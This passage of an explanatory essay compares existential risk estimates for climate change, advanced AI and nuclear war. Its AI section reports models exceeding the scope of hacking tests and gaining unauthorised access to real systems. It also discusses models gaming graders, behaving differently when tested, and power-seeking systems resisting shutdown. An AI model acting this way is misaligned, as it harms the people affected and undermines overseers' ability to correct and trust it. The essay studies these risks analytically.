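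Some years could be much worse than these averages. Gaupp and colleagues calculated how often the world's five main growing regions would have poor weather for the same crop in the same year. For maize, the annual chance rises from about 6% in the historical climate to 54% at 2°C of warming. Poor weather here means any conditions as bad as those associated with the worst quarter of harvests, which is a low threshold. Halstead puts the expected loss at only about 0.3% of the 2018 maize harvest. The effects of extreme warming are harder to judge. Keith Wiebe, who led one of the food studies in Halstead's report and reviewed the report, disagreed with some of its claims about farming in a much hotter world.

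Economists estimate the total damage in two ways. Bottom-up studies add up the effects on farming, health, energy, flooding and so on, and typically find that 4°C would cost about 5% of world output. Top-down studies look at how economies have responded to unusually hot or cold years, and some put the loss at around 25%. The gap is even wider for India. Two bottom-up studies estimate that 4°C would reduce its income per person in 2100 by 8% and 15%, while a top-down study by Burke and colleagues estimates a reduction of 80%.

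Even after an 80% loss, Indians in 2100 would be more than three times as rich as they were when Halstead wrote, because the calculation assumes very fast growth. The case for optimism depends heavily on that assumption. Halstead notes that some countries, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa, have never had sustained growth, and that a pandemic or nuclear war could leave future generations poorer than today's. Halstead prefers the bottom-up studies, but accepts that they leave out tipping points, conflict and possible harm to long-run growth.

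Newer research casts doubt on the 5% figure. Neal, Newell and Pitman argued in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damages of severe warming* (2025) that earlier top-down studies considered only each country's own weather, although a drought abroad can also raise prices and interrupt supplies. When they included weather in the rest of the world, the projected loss of output in 2100 on a high-emissions path rose from about 11% to 40%. In another high estimate, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz calculated in 2024 that past emissions had already committed the world to losing 19% of its income by mid-century, but they retracted the paper in December 2025 after other economists showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the results.

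Top-down estimates are fragile, but the work of Neal and colleagues still weakens Halstead's case for expecting modest economic damage. It weakens the case against expecting extinction much less. Halstead had already considered a 40% loss at 4°C for India and Pakistan, and calculated that a 5% chance of it meant an expected loss of 2%. That calculation leaves out the damage from milder, more likely warming. Even so, if average incomes grow by several hundred per cent this century, people could lose 40% of that higher income and still be better off than today.

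### Tipping points and runaway warming

Gradual warming is not the only danger. Past a tipping point, part of the climate system moves into a new state that may be very hard to reverse. Halstead is most concerned about three:

- **The Atlantic overturning circulation**, a system of currents that carries heat northwards, could collapse. This would cool and dry the lands around the North Atlantic and probably weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa. Models give a 1–5% chance of collapse at 4°C, which Halstead thinks is probably too low.
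- **The West Antarctic ice sheet** could collapse and raise sea levels by about 5 metres over 100 years, flooding many large cities.
- **Low clouds over the oceans** could break up if carbon dioxide rose from about 415 parts per million to 1,200 or more. This might add 8°C within years or decades, on top of the 5°C that the carbon dioxide would already have caused.

The loss of clouds would come closest to ending civilisation. In a 2019 modelling study, Schneider and colleagues found that clouds could break up and temperatures jump if carbon dioxide reached about 1,200 parts per million. Scientists disagree about whether this effect is real, and the geological record cannot settle the question. For one of the hottest periods, about 50 million years ago, the best temperature records have only about one reading every 4,000 years, too few to show a jump that took decades. Halstead expects that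 such a jump would starve hundreds of millions or even billions of people and make the tropics almost uninhabitable. Farming would probably continue in places like Canada and Russia, and civilisation would survive, though "greatly diminished". Halstead puts the chance of reaching 1,200 parts per million this century at below 0.1%.

Steffen and colleagues warned in 2018 that warming of only 2°C might start a chain of feedbacks leading to a "Hothouse Earth". Halstead replies that, by their own figures, these feedbacks would add only 0.47°C by 2100. Three million years ago, the Earth was about 3°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, and no such chain reaction occurred.

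Runaway warming would be far worse. In a runaway greenhouse, the oceans evaporate and the water vapour traps so much heat that the planet cannot cool down, as probably happened on Venus. Burning all 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would raise carbon dioxide to about 1,600 parts per million. One model comes close to a runaway at 3,300, but only under its most alarming assumptions, and in several others it takes 10,000 or more. But one researcher told Halstead that burning everything would carry about a 10% risk of a runaway or of a moist greenhouse, a slightly milder state with average temperatures of about 67°C.

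A reader later objected that the planet might start moving towards a moist greenhouse after about 10°C of warming, long before it reached 67°C. Halstead agreed that this part of the report needed revising but still thought Ord's estimate was too high.

### The resulting estimates

Halstead uses three rough calculations to estimate the chance that climate change will directly cause human extinction at any time in the future.

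| Route to extinction | Chance of the first step | Chance of the second step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway or moist greenhouse | 1 in 500,000 that people burn all the fuel | 1 in 10 that this starts it | 1 in 5 million |
| Warming of about 10°C | 1 in 500,000 that people burn all the fuel | 1 in 6 that it gets this hot | 1 in 3 million |
| Loss of clouds | 1 in 100,000 that carbon dioxide passes 1,200 parts per million | 1 in 2 that the effect is real | 1 in 200,000 |

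All three calculations assume that the final step would kill everyone, which Halstead doubts for the second and third. The report concludes that it is hard to get the direct risk above 1 in 100,000. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 covers only the next hundred years, so the real difference between the two estimates is more than a factor of 100.

Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk is also about 1 in 100,000, and pessimistic assumptions raise it to 1 in 1,000. But this calculation includes only the risk that climate change contributes to a war between major powers and that the war leads to an existential catastrophe. Halstead also thinks that extreme warming would make it harder to recover from a pandemic or nuclear war, but the calculation doesn't include that.

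### The case for studying the worst outcomes

Two weeks before Halstead's report came out, Luke Kemp and ten colleagues made the opposing case in *Climate Endgame* (2022). They argued that scientists know too little about the worst outcomes to rule them out, and called the subject "dangerously underexplored", but did not estimate the probability of extinction. In their view, climate change could set off other disasters such as wars and epidemics, or leave people unable to recover from one. It could also put many smaller strains on societies at the same time, until several systems fail together.

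No single event in such a cascade has to be extreme. Drought might ruin harvests in several countries at once. Their governments might then ban food exports, causing prices to rise sharply elsewhere and a state already deep in debt to collapse. Kemp and colleagues wanted researchers to study such chains directly, including how they would interact with other global dangers.

Jehn and colleagues, whose work Kemp's group cited, had written that researchers "severely neglected" warming of 3°C and above. In discussions after the report's publication, Halstead replied that almost every study of climate impacts gives results for 4.4°C. Halstead also found errors in *Climate Endgame*. One was its statement that faster economic growth could make RCP8.5 35% more likely. The study it cited had found a greater than 35% chance of exceeding the carbon dioxide levels in RCP8.5. That finding is more alarming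 than the mistaken version, though Halstead's reasons for thinking RCP8.5 unlikely would apply to it too.

Both sides have a point about neglected research. Many studies cover warming of 4.4°C, but Halstead says there is much less research on warming above 5°C, and none on the effects of the 13°C that might follow a loss of clouds. Halstead thinks this gap matters little because the world is so unlikely to get that hot. Kemp's group worries that much less warming could end civilisation if societies are fragile, and better estimates of climate sensitivity do not address that worry.

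When critics raised the risk of cascades, Halstead asked for a concrete chain of events that the report had missed. The report already covered crops, drought, migration, conflict and economic losses, and Halstead could not see how 4°C of warming would make much difference to whether civilisation collapsed or recovered if it would reduce output by only about 5%. Asking for a specific mechanism is fair, since anyone can say of any risk that everything is connected. But the 5% figure is a poor answer to the critics because it comes from adding up the damage to separate sectors and leaves out conflict and tipping points, so it cannot rule out a collapse in which several sectors fail together.

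### Can anyone be this confident?

Some critics think that estimates as low as 1 in 100,000 require more certainty than anyone could have about the climate and human society. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Halstead's argument contains a serious mistake, and that, if it does, the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000. This possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, about thirty times the risk from the 10°C calculation in the table. If the chance of a serious mistake is 10%, it adds 1 in 10,000.

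Halstead admits to not knowing how to put a limit on this kind of uncertainty, but argues that the unknown risks of emitting and not emitting may roughly cancel out, because without carbon emissions the Earth might enter another ice age, which would also threaten farming. This argument is weak because climate models show no new ice age for 50,000 years as long as carbon dioxide stays above 300 parts per million, and humans have already survived ice ages. Elsewhere in the report, Halstead argues that uncertainty strengthens the case for cutting emissions, because unexpectedly high warming would do much more harm than unexpectedly low warming would prevent.

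The geological record is better evidence. Halstead finds no ecological disaster linked to high temperatures or rapid warming in the past 145 million years, even when the planet was 17°C hotter than in pre-industrial times. Kemp's group is right that a lack of evidence for catastrophe does not prove safety, but it is some evidence of safety when researchers have looked where signs of catastrophe should be. Still, the world warmed by only about 0.05°C per century at the start of that hot period, compared with about 1.5°C per century on current policy, and no species then depended on farming. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody would be alive to study it if warming had killed everything.

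Skilled forecasters cannot easily get around these problems. What We Owe The Future's *Supplementary Materials* describe a study in which superforecasters considered 22 questions about long-term climate risk. They started with outcomes that people can check later, such as cereal yields and the cost of solar energy, and then discussed the larger questions more broadly, including extinction. Skill at forecasting cereal yields is only slight evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

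Someone could therefore accept all of Halstead's climate science and still put the total existential risk at 1 in 10,000, or even close to Ord's 1 in 1,000. To justify a much higher figure, they would need an argument about how societies collapse. *Climate Endgame* proposes research on that question but gives no estimate.

### Low existential risk and enormous harm

The philosopher Émile Torres complained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) that people who read Halstead and 80,000 Hours come away with "a rosy picture of the climate crisis". But Halstead calls climate change one of the most important problems in the world, and ranks AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war above it mainly because they are so neglected. Halstead also expects the worst harm to fall on poor countries near the equator, which have done the least to cause climate change.

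Climate change could kill a huge number of people even if its chance of causing extinction is tiny. The *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* gives about 5 million extra deaths a year as a high estimate for the effects of heat, and describes it as probably too high. Suppose the true figure is one million a year for fifty years, or 50 million deaths. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. Among people living now and in the next few decades, heat would therefore cause about 600 times as many expected deaths as the risk of extinction.

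The comparison reverses if all later generations count. With 80,000 Hours' figure of a million future generations, each of eight billion people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 80 billion lives. A donor who cares mainly about the next fifty years should therefore follow new estimates of heat deaths and crop losses closely. A longtermist donor would learn more from research on whether civilisation could collapse in a hotter world and fail to recover.

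## How large is the risk from advanced AI, and what supports the estimates?

People estimate the risk from AI by combining arguments about how future systems might behave, expert judgement, and observations of how today's systems behave. Nobody has a model of how a more capable AI system could lead to the collapse of civilisation that is comparable to the models used for nuclear winter and climate change. Scientists can check parts of those estimates against physical evidence, for example by burning building materials and weighing the soot, or by comparing a model with past temperatures.

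Estimates made this way vary widely. Ord put the risk at 1 in 10 over a century. Superforecasters in tournaments have mostly given lower figures than AI specialists. One prominent safety researcher said in November 2026 that, if AI development continues at full speed, the chance of an AI takeover within three years is about 1 in 2. Breaking the argument into steps helps explain why informed people disagree so much.

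### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to do this. It is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They understand what they could gain from having power over people.

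Power is useful for almost any objective. A misaligned system, meaning one with objectives its makers did not intend, might therefore try to get money, computers and influence, and to stop people from switching it off. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

The argument has six steps, all about the world by 2070. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six happen. The table also shows the result when each step's probability is 20 percentage points lower than Carlsmith's, and when each is 20 points higher, capped at 99%.

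| Step | Carlsmith | Product so far | 20 points lower | 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 45% | 85% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 60% | 99% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 20% | 60% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 45% | 85% |
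| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 20% | 60% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 75% | 99% |
| **All six steps** | **about 5%** | | **about 0.4%** | **about 25%** |

Two people who differ by at most 40 percentage points on any one step can therefore reach final estimates that differ by a factor of about 70. Carlsmith's tests with low and high inputs gave results from 1% to 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind. By May 2022, the central estimate had risen above 10%.

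After the first two steps, the third and fifth lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith thought developers would find it hard to control the objectives of systems selected only for good performance, but that ordinary testing would expose many of the problems before anyone used the systems. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humanity losing all its power.

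Multiplying many steps can also bias the answer. People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so a longer chain tends to produce a lower number. They may also fail to fully imagine a world in which all the earlier steps have come true. Carlsmith tried a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but admitted to having grown used to the original six. The product is also a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the steps were false.

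Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% was much too low. Some people reach higher figures partly because they start from what has to go right. If a good outcome needs five separate successes, each 90% likely, the chance that at least one fails is 41%. Both this approach and starting from what has to go wrong can bias the estimate.

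Carlsmith also gave reasons to suspect that the estimate was too high. Such specific stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people Carlsmith discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

### What AI could do by late 2026

Much of the first step, which in 2021 was a forecast about the next fifty years, now seems to be true. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so the size of the change is more informative than the exact percentage.

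Evidence from mathematics is much easier to check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That May, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

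Proving a theorem is still different from running a long project, let alone taking power from people who resist. A computer can check a proof at once, while someone who runs a company or plans a campaign may wait months for an unclear answer. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, found a similar difference in its June evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model completed some software tasks that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests, but it sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

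That judgement applied to one model in June, and METR's tests were too easy to show the upper limit of what it could do. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Outsiders cannot easily check how much AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might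 already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Low risk in July, high risk within three years

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a much more alarming judgement in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

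*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a press report on the lectures, describes how Christiano thinks this could happen. Training rewards AI systems for high scores, which they can learn to get by gaming the grading instead of doing what people want. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he doubted that any single current method had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

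In the interview, Christiano also says there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and he thinks the risk of takeover in that year is closer to 10% than to 1%. If that risk is 10% and takeover requires superintelligence, takeover would follow in about 30% of the cases where superintelligence arrives within the year. Someone who accepted the one in three chance but thought takeover would follow in only 3% of those cases would put the year's risk at 1%.

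METR reached a very different conclusion about the models that existed in July when it reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which is itself built as a chain of claims. Two of these claims are that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting them in most situations without Anthropic's knowledge is "very unlikely". Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards, which it thinks are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models did have such misalignment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that the company had raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

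Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing from it.

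The two judgements are compatible, because METR rated models that existed in July 2026 and Christiano forecast what later models might do. Models too weak to take over carry little risk of takeover, even if nobody knows what their goals are. METR's main reason for the low rating would no longer hold if models became much more capable. The rating would be far more reassuring about the future if it rested on evidence that Anthropic had given its models the right goals.

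METR's review does not support Christiano's numbers, however, because it gives no probability that future models will be both powerful and misaligned. Christiano's figures for that are one expert's judgement, and they depend on what people decide to do. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants companies to pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment methods are ready. If they did, his 50/50 estimate would no longer apply.

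### How today's systems behave

AI systems have already gone beyond what people asked them to do. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

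Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

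These incidents show that a capable system can do real harm while pursuing an assigned task. They are weaker evidence that AI systems seek power for themselves, since the models were trying to complete hacking exercises and, in the four cases that Anthropic found, had false information about where they were. The numbers are also hard to generalise, because the rate of nine in 43 comes from a test designed to draw out hacking, and most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to cause this kind of harm.

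Good behaviour in tests can mislead too. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds to Carlsmith's argument the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in real use. A system that knew this could behave well during tests and badly in real use. In its own risk assessment, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

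### The case against power-seeking

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the most careful sceptical argument. The usual case for worry starts from the idea that power would help with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts this but points out that it does not follow that an agent will seek power, let alone enough to ruin humanity. Almost nobody wants to rule the world, for example. Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

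AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe only if they were so badly misaligned that they cared very little whether they disempowered everyone. Thorstad argues that the standard examples of misalignment are far less severe. In one, an agent that earned rewards when it saw no dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Both were simple systems with little understanding of what people wanted. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

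Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. In a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each containing several possible states, or shut down and stay in one state forever. Each state carries a reward. Of all the ways to rearrange the rewards among the states, at least as many make entering a room the best choice as make shutting down the best choice, because a room has more states where the highest reward might be. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents will tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown.

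Thorstad objects that real goals do not come from randomly shuffled rewards. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her was very unlikely to prefer the opposite, because of their upbringing and moral learning. Training might similarly make harmful goals unlikely in an AI system.

Another objection uses a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. The same theorem then implies that most agents would tend to go there. Either this is true and developers have an easy way to make AI safe, or it is false and counting options tells us little about what an agent will do.

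Thorstad's criticism of the theorem is convincing, so the theorem should not be treated as evidence that AI will try to take over. The criticism weakens Carlsmith's argument less, because that argument needs only some of the systems in use to seek power. No single system has to aim to rule the world, since Carlsmith's fifth step concerns the combined effect of many systems. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because what a chatbot says about an imaginary case may differ from what an agent does when it has tools and a difficult task. The hacking incidents show systems overstepping in practice, though Thorstad could fairly answer that the incidents fall far short of an attempt to disempower humanity.

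Thorstad also gives no probability of catastrophe, and a flaw in an argument that AI is dangerous is not evidence that it is safe. A reader might take the first two of Carlsmith's steps as certain but be persuaded enough by Thorstad to lower the third and fifth from 40% to 10% each. The combined probability would then be 100% × 100% × 10% × 65% × 10% × 95%, or about 0.6%. That is far below most worried people's estimates, but still about six times the 1 in 1,000 that Ord gave for nuclear war or climate change.

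### Past extinctions and earlier technologies

Other sceptics cite humanity's long survival. This is a good reason to think that the natural risk of extinction is low, but it reveals little about AI, because people have not had to survive alongside anything that could outthink them. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural dangers had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving that long would have been only about 5%.

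People worried about AI draw the opposite lesson from the history of other species. They argue that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans mainly because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. People can also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved. The analogy is a reason for caution, but it cannot provide a probability.

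The record of earlier technologies is more relevant. People have invented many dangerous things, and none has ended civilisation. If there had been a hundred such technologies, each with a 3% risk of existential catastrophe, the chance that none would have caused one is about 5%, so the record is evidence against an average risk that high. With a 1% risk each, the chance is 37%. The record therefore cannot rule out a 1% risk even for a typical dangerous technology, and AI may not be typical.

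People have also held back technologies that looked profitable or useful. Carlsmith mentions that accidents reduced the use of nuclear power, that fewer countries built nuclear weapons than one might have predicted in 1950, and that human cloning has stayed off limits mostly for ethical reasons. Long before any AI system could take over, some might steal money or seize infrastructure, and alarmed governments might respond with bans or strict rules.

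This is probably the best historical argument for optimism, but the process takes time and depends on people noticing the failures. If AI speeds up its own development, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has learned from the early accidents. A company that slows down alone also risks falling behind its competitors. And a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years, until people could no longer correct it.

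An older sceptical argument is that the risk from advanced AI is too distant to worry about, but progress since then has made this hard to defend. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects examples, including claims that superintelligence is hundreds of years away and that worrying about it is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The survey treats scepticism as a set of mistakes, so it is a poor guide to the strongest sceptics. Thorstad's argument is not weakened by recent progress because it does not depend on AI staying weak.

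### Whether a catastrophe happens, and when

Most of the 2026 news about AI capabilities is evidence about timing. Carlsmith gave a 52% chance that the first two steps would both be true by 2070. Someone who now considers them certain, and changes nothing else, gets 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 10%. This is roughly double Carlsmith's original estimate, and it is the most that evidence about these two steps alone can raise it. The increase is smaller for anyone who already thought the two steps more likely than Carlsmith did. If someone was 95% sure that both would come true this century, becoming certain would raise their hundred-year estimate by only about a twentieth of its previous value.

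Faster progress can still raise the risk indirectly, by leaving less time to solve alignment and to learn from accidents. The share of AI research done by AI therefore probably matters more than AI's success in mathematics. A model that designs its successors might shorten the time people have to prepare, which proving famous theorems would not necessarily do.

Observations about the later steps bear more directly on whether a catastrophe happens. The risk would look greater if capable systems took real opportunities to gain power when they believed nobody was watching, or if fixes that worked on one generation of models failed on the next. It would look smaller if researchers could identify a system's goals without relying on its behaviour in tests. How people respond to accidents also matters. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, which is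 a very small example of the kind of correction sceptics expect.

Christiano's forecast could be wrong about when superintelligent systems will arrive or about how dangerous they will be. If they arrive by late 2029 and people keep control of them for years afterwards, that would be strong evidence that the danger was smaller than Christiano thought. If none have arrived by then, Christiano will have been wrong about the timing, but a donor will have learned much less about the danger.

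## Do the links between the three risks change their order?

Most estimates consider each of these risks separately. But climate damage or a race to build advanced AI could lead to a nuclear war, and that war could determine which countries are left to build the AI. Estimates of the chance that nuclear war directly kills everyone leave out these links, so some researchers argue that such estimates miss most of what matters.

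A simple formula gives the size of a link between two catastrophes, A and B:

> indirect risk from A = chance of A × (risk from B if A happens − risk from B if A does not happen)

80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 1 in 10. If such a war raised the existential risk from AI from Ord's estimate of 10% to 11%, the indirect risk would be 10% × 1%, or 1 in 1,000. That is ten times 80,000 Hours' estimate of the whole existential risk from nuclear war. If the war instead lowered the AI risk to 9%, the link would reduce total risk by the same amount. A slight effect on a large risk can therefore matter a great deal, but only if researchers can tell whether the effect is harmful or helpful.

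### Climate change as a cause of war

In its climate profile, 80,000 Hours describes how warming could lead to war, though it calls the whole account speculative. Droughts, heat and floods reduce harvests and incomes. Governments then collect less tax, and people who blame them for the hardship may rebel or leave. The most likely result is civil war in countries that are already unstable. The damage would threaten civilisation only if it pushed major powers into fighting each other. For example, water shortages could worsen the dispute between India and Pakistan over Kashmir.

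How far each step leads to the next depends on what governments do. A two-metre rise in sea level would displace about 2.5% of the world's population if nobody prepared, but fewer than half a million people if governments built dikes and other defences.

Halstead has argued in online discussions that the literature contains no evidence of climate change causing a war between states. The wars that worry people most, between the United States and either China or Russia, have more obvious potential causes, such as a shift in power, a commitment to defend Taiwan, or a false alarm. This is a good reason to doubt that climate change is a main cause of great-power war. The argument is weaker for India and Pakistan, which share rivers, and we can't tell from past wars what 3°C of warming would do.

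Halstead's estimates of the indirect risk cover only this route through great-power war. The best guess is 1 in 100,000, and the figure on pessimistic assumptions is 1 in 1,000. Many pairs of probabilities would produce these figures. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a climate-induced war and a 1 in 100 chance that it ruins humanity's future would give the best guess, and making each ten times as likely would give the pessimistic figure. It is easy to be wrong by a factor of ten about both probabilities, because nobody has observed either event.

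Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the climate profile, did a similar calculation for nuclear war. Hilton put the indirect existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 and assumed that climate change was responsible for 1% of it, which gives 1 in 100,000. This matches Halstead's best guess, but the 1% is a subjective judgement, so the match is only weak confirmation.

Hilton's method does set a useful limit, because climate change's contribution through nuclear war cannot exceed the total existential risk from nuclear war. 80,000 Hours now puts that total at about 1 in 10,000, so a 1% share would be only 1 in a million. Yet its climate profile still puts climate change's contribution to other existential risks at about 1 in 10,000. If all of that came through nuclear war, climate change would have to be responsible for every nuclear catastrophe. The two estimates are consistent only if most of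 the climate contribution comes through other dangers, such as pandemics or AI, and there is even less research on those links.

### AI and nuclear deterrence

AI could affect the risk of nuclear war more directly. Deterrence works as long as each nuclear power expects that it could hit back after an attack. Better sensors and more accurate weapons could let an attacker find and destroy the other side's nuclear forces first. A state that feared this might launch at the first warning instead of waiting to be sure. Cyberattacks on command systems could have a similar effect if leaders doubted that their orders would get through.

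The same technology could also make war less likely. An early-warning system that was better at telling missiles from harmless signals would give leaders more time and fewer false alarms. In 1983 such a system might have spared Petrov the decision, but one that sent its warnings straight to the people with launch authority would have bypassed the officer who doubted them. 80,000 Hours lists these possibilities and says it isn't sure how autonomous command systems would change the overall risk. It doesn't measure how often any of them happens, so its list doesn't justify multiplying the nuclear estimate by any particular number.

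AI could also make a nuclear war more destructive. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised funders on existential risk, agrees that today's arsenals are very unlikely to kill everyone directly, but he pointed out in an online comment that future arsenals could be far larger (Shulman 2020, *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*). The United States was then spending about a thirtieth of its economy, or $700 billion a year, on its military. If it went back to the Cold War share of a tenth and spent half of that on missiles costing $50 million each, it could buy about 21,000 a year. With several warheads on each missile, the United States and China could build millions of warheads in a decade or so. If AI and robots greatly increased economic growth, the totals could be larger by orders of magnitude.

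Shulman's comment also covers other weapons that states might use at the same time, including engineered diseases and swarms of drones that could hunt survivors in bunkers. This weakens one of Rodriguez's main reasons for optimism, that scattered groups of survivors would face separate dangers, because a pandemic could reach many of them. But the arms race Shulman describes would take years and be hard to hide, so it is a reason to watch arsenal sizes rather than to assume the worst now.

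### An AI race as a reason to attack

A country that is losing a race to build advanced AI might start a war to stop the winner. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) explains why this could happen even if every leader behaved rationally. The argument applies to a period when AI automates scientific research, so that military technology changes much faster than now.

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some deal that both would prefer. The political scientist James Fearon studied why states fight anyway, and one reason is that they cannot trust each other to keep the deal. Suppose a state lagging in AI would keep 30% of what it values if it attacked now. If it waited, it would keep 60% under an agreement to share the benefits of AI, but only 5% if the leading state broke the agreement once nobody could punish it. The lagging state does better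 by attacking unless it thinks there is at least a 45% chance that the leading state will keep its word. States normally keep many promises because they will have to deal with each other again, but a country with overwhelming technology might no longer need to.

Secrecy makes this worse. A state might believe it was ahead but be unable to prove it without revealing how its technology worked. Its rival might then attack because it wrongly believed it was about to lose. Leaders would also have to make these judgements under stress and about technologies that few people understood. Some might have personal reasons to fight, if AI offered them a way to stay in power without their people's support.

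The argument is plausible, but it comes almost entirely from theory. In the closest historical case, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its lead, and the Soviet Union did not attack to end it. Any country that attacks a nuclear power today risks devastating retaliation, so it would have to think losing the race was about as bad as being destroyed. Cotton-Barratt gives no probability, but could not tell which of three dangers from AI was the largest: misaligned systems, permanent totalitarian rule or nuclear war.

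Most of Cotton-Barratt's remedies involve AI policy rather than arms control. They include agreements to share power over AI, and AI inspectors that could check a rival's progress without revealing the rival's secrets. Someone who accepted the whole argument might therefore raise their estimate of nuclear risk and respond by putting more money into AI governance.

### Nuclear war and who builds AI

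Shulman made the best-known case for taking the links seriously in a reply to Vasco Grilo on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Grilo had calculated that the annual chance of extinction from nuclear war is close to zero, and guessed that this was a good guide to how much nuclear war matters for the long-term future. He also noticed that in such debates, when research shows that a well-understood danger is small, people who still want to call the risk high start to talk about dangers that are harder to study.

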